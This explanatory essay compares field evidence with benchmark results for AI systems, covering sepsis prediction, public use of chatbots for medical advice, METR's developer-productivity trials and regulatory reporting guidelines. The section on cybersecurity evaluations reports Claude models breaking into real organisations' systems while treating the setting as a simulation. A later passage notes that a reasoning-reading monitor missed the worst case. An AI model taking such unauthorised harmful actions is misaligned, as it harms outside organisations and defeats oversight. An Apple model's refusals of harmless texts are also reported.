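The results were close to Epic's at two health systems and better at the other two. The old model, which ran in the background on the same patients, scored between 0.65 and 0.84. Each health system had first adjusted the new model using its own past patients' records. The adjustment may have helped, but the study therefore doesn't show how well the model works without it.

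Even at MetroHealth, where the AUROC was highest, four out of five flagged patients didn't have sepsis. Only about 18 in every 1,000 patients there had it. At the chosen threshold, the model flagged about 11 of those 18, but it also flagged 4% of the other 982, or about 39 people. When a condition is rare, even a model that ranks patients well produces many false alarms.

The burden on staff also depends on how soon they expect sepsis to follow an alert. The model recalculates its scores every 15 minutes and can flag the same patient many times. To find patients who would develop sepsis within 12 hours, staff would have to deal with 21 to 35 alerts for each correct one, compared with 4 to 8 over a whole hospital stay. Hospitals can silence repeated alerts, but this doesn't make the remaining ones more accurate.

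The study has other limits. Following Epic's advice, the researchers left out patients who developed sepsis in the first hour before a blood count was available. They made up 10% to 30% of sepsis cases, depending on the health system. The definition of sepsis also required doctors to have ordered antibiotics and a culture (a laboratory test for infection). An alert could prompt those orders and so help make its own prediction count as correct. Wong and colleagues found no rise in recorded sepsis after the new model arrived, which makes a large effect of this kind less likely. They did not study whether the alerts saved lives.

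### When members of the public ask for medical advice

The sepsis model reads its data directly from hospital records, but a chatbot depends on what its user chooses to write. Its advice also helps only if the user understands and follows it. *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (Bean, Payne and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 1,298 adults in the United Kingdom.

Three doctors wrote ten descriptions of a person with a health problem and agreed on the right response to each, from staying at home to calling an ambulance. Four other doctors listed the medical conditions that might be causing each problem. The researchers then randomly assigned participants to use one of three language models (GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+) or any other source they would normally use at home. Most people in this control group used a search engine or went straight to a website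 they trusted. Each participant received up to two descriptions, and the researchers collected 600 responses from each of the four groups.

| | Named a relevant condition | Chose the right response |
|---|---|---|
| Models alone, given the full description | 94.9% | 56.3% |
| People using the models | Below 34.5% | Below 44.2% |

People with a model were no better than the control group at choosing a response and significantly worse at naming a relevant condition. The control group's odds of naming one were 1.76 times as high. If a third of the people with a model succeeded, that would mean about 47% of the control group did.

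The models lost their advantage in their conversations with users. A relevant condition came up in only 66% to 73% of the conversations, compared with at least 91% of cases when the models read the full description. In 16 of the 30 conversations that the researchers read closely, the user's first message left out necessary information. Even when a model made the right suggestion, many users left it out of their final answers. The models mentioned an average of 2.2 conditions per conversation, of which only about a third were correct, and users had to choose among them. When two users described the symptoms of a brain haemorrhage in very similar words, a model told one to seek emergency care and the other to lie down in a dark room.

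Standard tests would not have predicted these results. Bean and colleagues gave the models 236 medical licensing exam questions on the same conditions, and in several cases a model scored above 80% where fewer than 20% of its users succeeded. They also replaced the participants with a language model told to act as a patient. These simulated patients named a relevant condition 60.7% of the time, far more often than real people did, and their scores on the ten descriptions were unrelated to the real participants' scores.

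The participants were paid £2.25 to read about an imaginary illness, and people with real symptoms might try harder or panic. The researchers collected the data between August and October 2024, so the models are now old. Newer models may ask better questions and give clearer advice, but higher exam scores wouldn't show that they do.

### Developers who thought AI had made them faster

Programmers are also poor judges of how much AI helps them. *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) reports a randomised trial for METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models. Sixteen experienced developers listed real tasks in software projects they had worked on for an average of five years. The researchers randomly allowed or barred AI use for each of the 246 tasks, which took two hours on average. Developers who used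 AI mostly used Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet in the code editor Cursor.

Before they started, the developers expected AI to shorten the work by 24%, and afterwards they believed it had shortened the work by 20%. Tasks actually took 19% longer when AI was allowed, with a 95% confidence interval from 2% to 39%. Specialists in economics had predicted a 39% reduction in time, and specialists in machine learning had predicted 38%.

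An earlier experiment reported a 56% speed-up, but its participants built a simple web server that had to pass a few automatic tests. The projects in METR's trial averaged over a million lines of code and had strict quality rules. Developers accepted fewer than 44% of the AI's suggestions and spent 9% of their time checking or cleaning up its output. In preliminary tests, AI agents working alone could often write the core of a solution but left out documentation or tests that the projects required. A benchmark that checks only whether the code works would count many of these solutions as successes.

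Becker and colleagues warn against applying their result to other settings. The developers knew their projects very well, which left less for AI to add. The same tools could have saved time on unfamiliar code or a new project. The estimate is also imprecise because the study included only 16 developers.

METR (2026) began a larger experiment in August 2025 with newer tools, 57 developers and more than 800 tasks. Ten developers from the original trial now took an estimated 18% less time with AI, with an interval from 38% less to 9% more. The 47 new developers took 4% less, with an interval from 15% less to 9% more. Neither result is statistically significant, and METR considers the data unreliable because many developers no longer wanted to work without AI.

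Some developers refused to take part, probably partly because pay had been cut from $150 to $50 an hour. Between 30% and 50% of the participants said they had held back tasks they didn't want to do without AI. Suppose a developer has nine tasks that take two hours each with or without AI, and one that takes two hours with AI and 20 without. AI would cut the total from 38 hours to 20, or by 47%. If the developer withholds the tenth task, the experiment will show no saving. METR therefore thinks its estimates probably understate the benefit, although it can't say by how much.

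In November 2026 METR piloted a design that avoids asking anyone to work without AI, described in *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026). METR randomly assigned participants to use either Claude Opus 4.6 or the newer Claude Fable 5, and gave each of them eight hours to make the same program run faster. The Fable 5 group needed about 4.4 hours to reach the level that the Opus 4.6 group reached in eight, a speed-up of 1.8 times. Because everyone does the same task, participants can't hold back the tasks that suit AI best. But the study covers only one task, and because it compares two models, it doesn't show how much either helps compared with no AI.

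### A simulation connected to the internet

Field evidence can also show that a test did not run under the conditions its designers assumed. On 30 July 2026, Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* disclosed that Claude models had broken into the real systems of three organisations during security tests. The models had been told they were in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had connected them to the internet.

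Anthropic had searched about 141,000 test transcripts for such cases, but that search missed a group of tests that also had internet access. In August, Anthropic found a fourth incident among those tests. It then searched about 481 million transcripts and found nothing else of similar severity.

In July Anthropic treated the incidents mainly as operational failures, because the models had repeatedly written that their surroundings were simulated. It revised this explanation in an assessment published in September. Its researchers restarted the most serious run from several points and added clearer signs that the internet was real, but the model, Claude Mythos 5, carried on until the evidence was unambiguous. Another model had recognised that its target was a real company but assumed the attack was allowed. Anthropic concluded that the models had reasoned in a biased way and acted recklessly,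 and that it should not have inferred what they believed from what they wrote.

Here, models took harmful actions in the real world while describing it as a test, whereas the usual worry is that a model will recognise a test and behave better than it would in real use. Any safety claim that depended on the tests being isolated was false while the connection was open, however careful the analysis of the results. Anthropic acknowledges that its checks before release had not revealed a risk of misbehaviour this serious. It had never run a security exercise that had no permitted solution and gave mixed signals about whether the environment was real.

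Anthropic has since built such an exercise. Claude Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in about 80% of runs, compared with about 30% for two newer models. But the exercise really is a simulation, and the newer models said so before they acted, so Anthropic is cautious about what the lower rate means for real settings. It considers the behaviour unlikely in ordinary use, where people don't ask the model to carry out an attack and the safeguards switched off for these tests are active.

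### What medicine asks for beyond a published result

Medical researchers have an established sequence for moving a system from test data to patients. *A primer on evaluation methods for large language models in healthcare* (McKinney, Vu and colleagues, 2026) describes three levels of evidence. Researchers first test the system on a benchmark or old records. They then run it silently on current patients, without letting its output affect care, which shows whether it works on live data and prevents its alerts from changing the outcomes they predict. Finally, they compare it with routine care in a randomised trial, the only stage that can show whether patients benefit.

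McKinney and colleagues also recommend external validation, which means testing a system at hospitals other than the one where its developers built it. Researchers should include consecutive patients rather than textbook cases, and check the results separately by age, sex, race and ethnicity. Bean and colleagues add that developers should test systems that the public will use directly with real people before release.

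Many journals require authors to follow a reporting guideline, a list of items that a paper must contain. Several guidelines cover AI:

- TRIPOD+AI (2024) covers studies of prediction models, and Wong and colleagues followed it in their evaluation of the second sepsis model. A related guideline, TRIPOD-LLM, covers language models.
- DECIDE-AI (2022) covers the first small studies in which doctors use a system with real patients. It asks how people worked with the system and what went wrong.
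- CONSORT-AI (2020) covers randomised trials. Authors have to state which version of the system they tested, how staff used its output and what errors it made.

Like the NeurIPS checklist, these guidelines govern what authors disclose and don't set a minimum level of performance. Regulators, who decide whether a company may sell a medical device, also have to deal with learned systems that change after approval. In December 2024 the US Food and Drug Administration issued final guidance on "predetermined change control plans" for devices that use AI. In such a plan, a manufacturer describes the changes it expects to make, how it will test each one and how it will manage the risks. If the agency authorises the plan along with the device, the manufacturer can make those changes without applying again.

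Monitoring after release can detect problems that earlier studies missed, but it may take a long time. Suppose a hospital has 25 sepsis cases a month and its model normally catches 60% of them. The standard error of one month's result is about 10 percentage points, so a fall to 50% could easily be chance. After four months and 100 cases, the standard error is about 5 points, and the same fall is harder to explain by chance. By then the model would have missed about ten more patients than usual.

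Automatic monitors work faster but can make mistakes. Anthropic tested whether its monitors would have caught the three incidents it disclosed in July. The monitors designed to block actions as they happen caught the incidents reliably. A monitor that reads a model's written reasoning afterwards would have missed the most serious one, because it concluded from that reasoning that no real system was involved.

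### The limits of field evidence

Field studies are often published late. The Michigan study appeared three years after Epic's first sepsis model went on the market, and the evaluation of the second model at four health systems came out four years after that model's release. Bean and colleagues published their results 16 months after collecting the data. Language models change much faster, so a field study may describe a model that few people still use. Researchers can lock a system to one version to get a clear result, but users may have moved to another version before the study ends.

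Companies sometimes test a different version of a model from the one that others can use. Pandey, Pandey and Raghu (2026), in *Confidently Wrong, Silently So*, examined the small language model that Apple lets developers build into apps. Apple had published test results for a specialised version that developers could not use. On 110 questions with a false premise, such as a question about something that doesn't exist, the available version confidently made up an answer 69% of the time. It also refused to summarise 18% of a set of harmless texts. Pandey and colleagues used fixed test questions and did not observe app users, so the audit does not show how often people encounter such failures.

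Studies without random assignment can also confuse the effect of a system with other differences between the people or firms that use it. Chen and Stratton (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm*, analysed 300 million work records from 718 firms that adopted AI coding tools at different times. They compared changes at firms that had just adopted the tools with changes at firms that hadn't yet. Coding productivity rose, but the firms' software output rose by less. With AI agents, colleagues took longer to review new code and sent more of it back for revision. Comparing changes removes the effect of fixed differences between firms, but the results could still mislead if firms tended to adopt AI just as their work was speeding up for another reason.

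The study covers far more people than METR's trials and follows the work beyond the individual programmer. METR's trials have the advantage of random assignment, although this didn't protect the second trial's results from the effects of developers holding tasks back. The two kinds of evidence are most convincing when they agree.

Companies also keep much of the best evidence private. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined how much AI was speeding up research inside the company. METR was able to publish its main conclusions, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying this evidence could help competitors. METR described in general terms what was missing, but readers can't check whether it supports the conclusions.

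### Was publication ever meant to license deployment?

Researchers can reply that none of this counts against the rules of conferences and journals. Venues accept papers so that others can examine the findings and build on them, and none of the venues compared earlier requires every paper to include results from real users. If they did, most new ideas would never be published, because researchers usually publish a method long before anyone makes a product from it. The sepsis model supports this reply, since hospitals were already using it when a published paper revealed how poorly it performed.

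The reply assumes that someone else checks a system before people depend on it. Wong and colleagues note that American health systems commonly install such prediction tools without testing them on their own patients. In August 2025, four years after the Michigan study, more than 100 healthcare organisations were still using Epic's first sepsis model. A hospital at least has the records to test a model itself. Surveys cited by Bean and colleagues suggest that one in six American adults asks a chatbot for health information at least once a month, and few of them can check how reliable the answers are.
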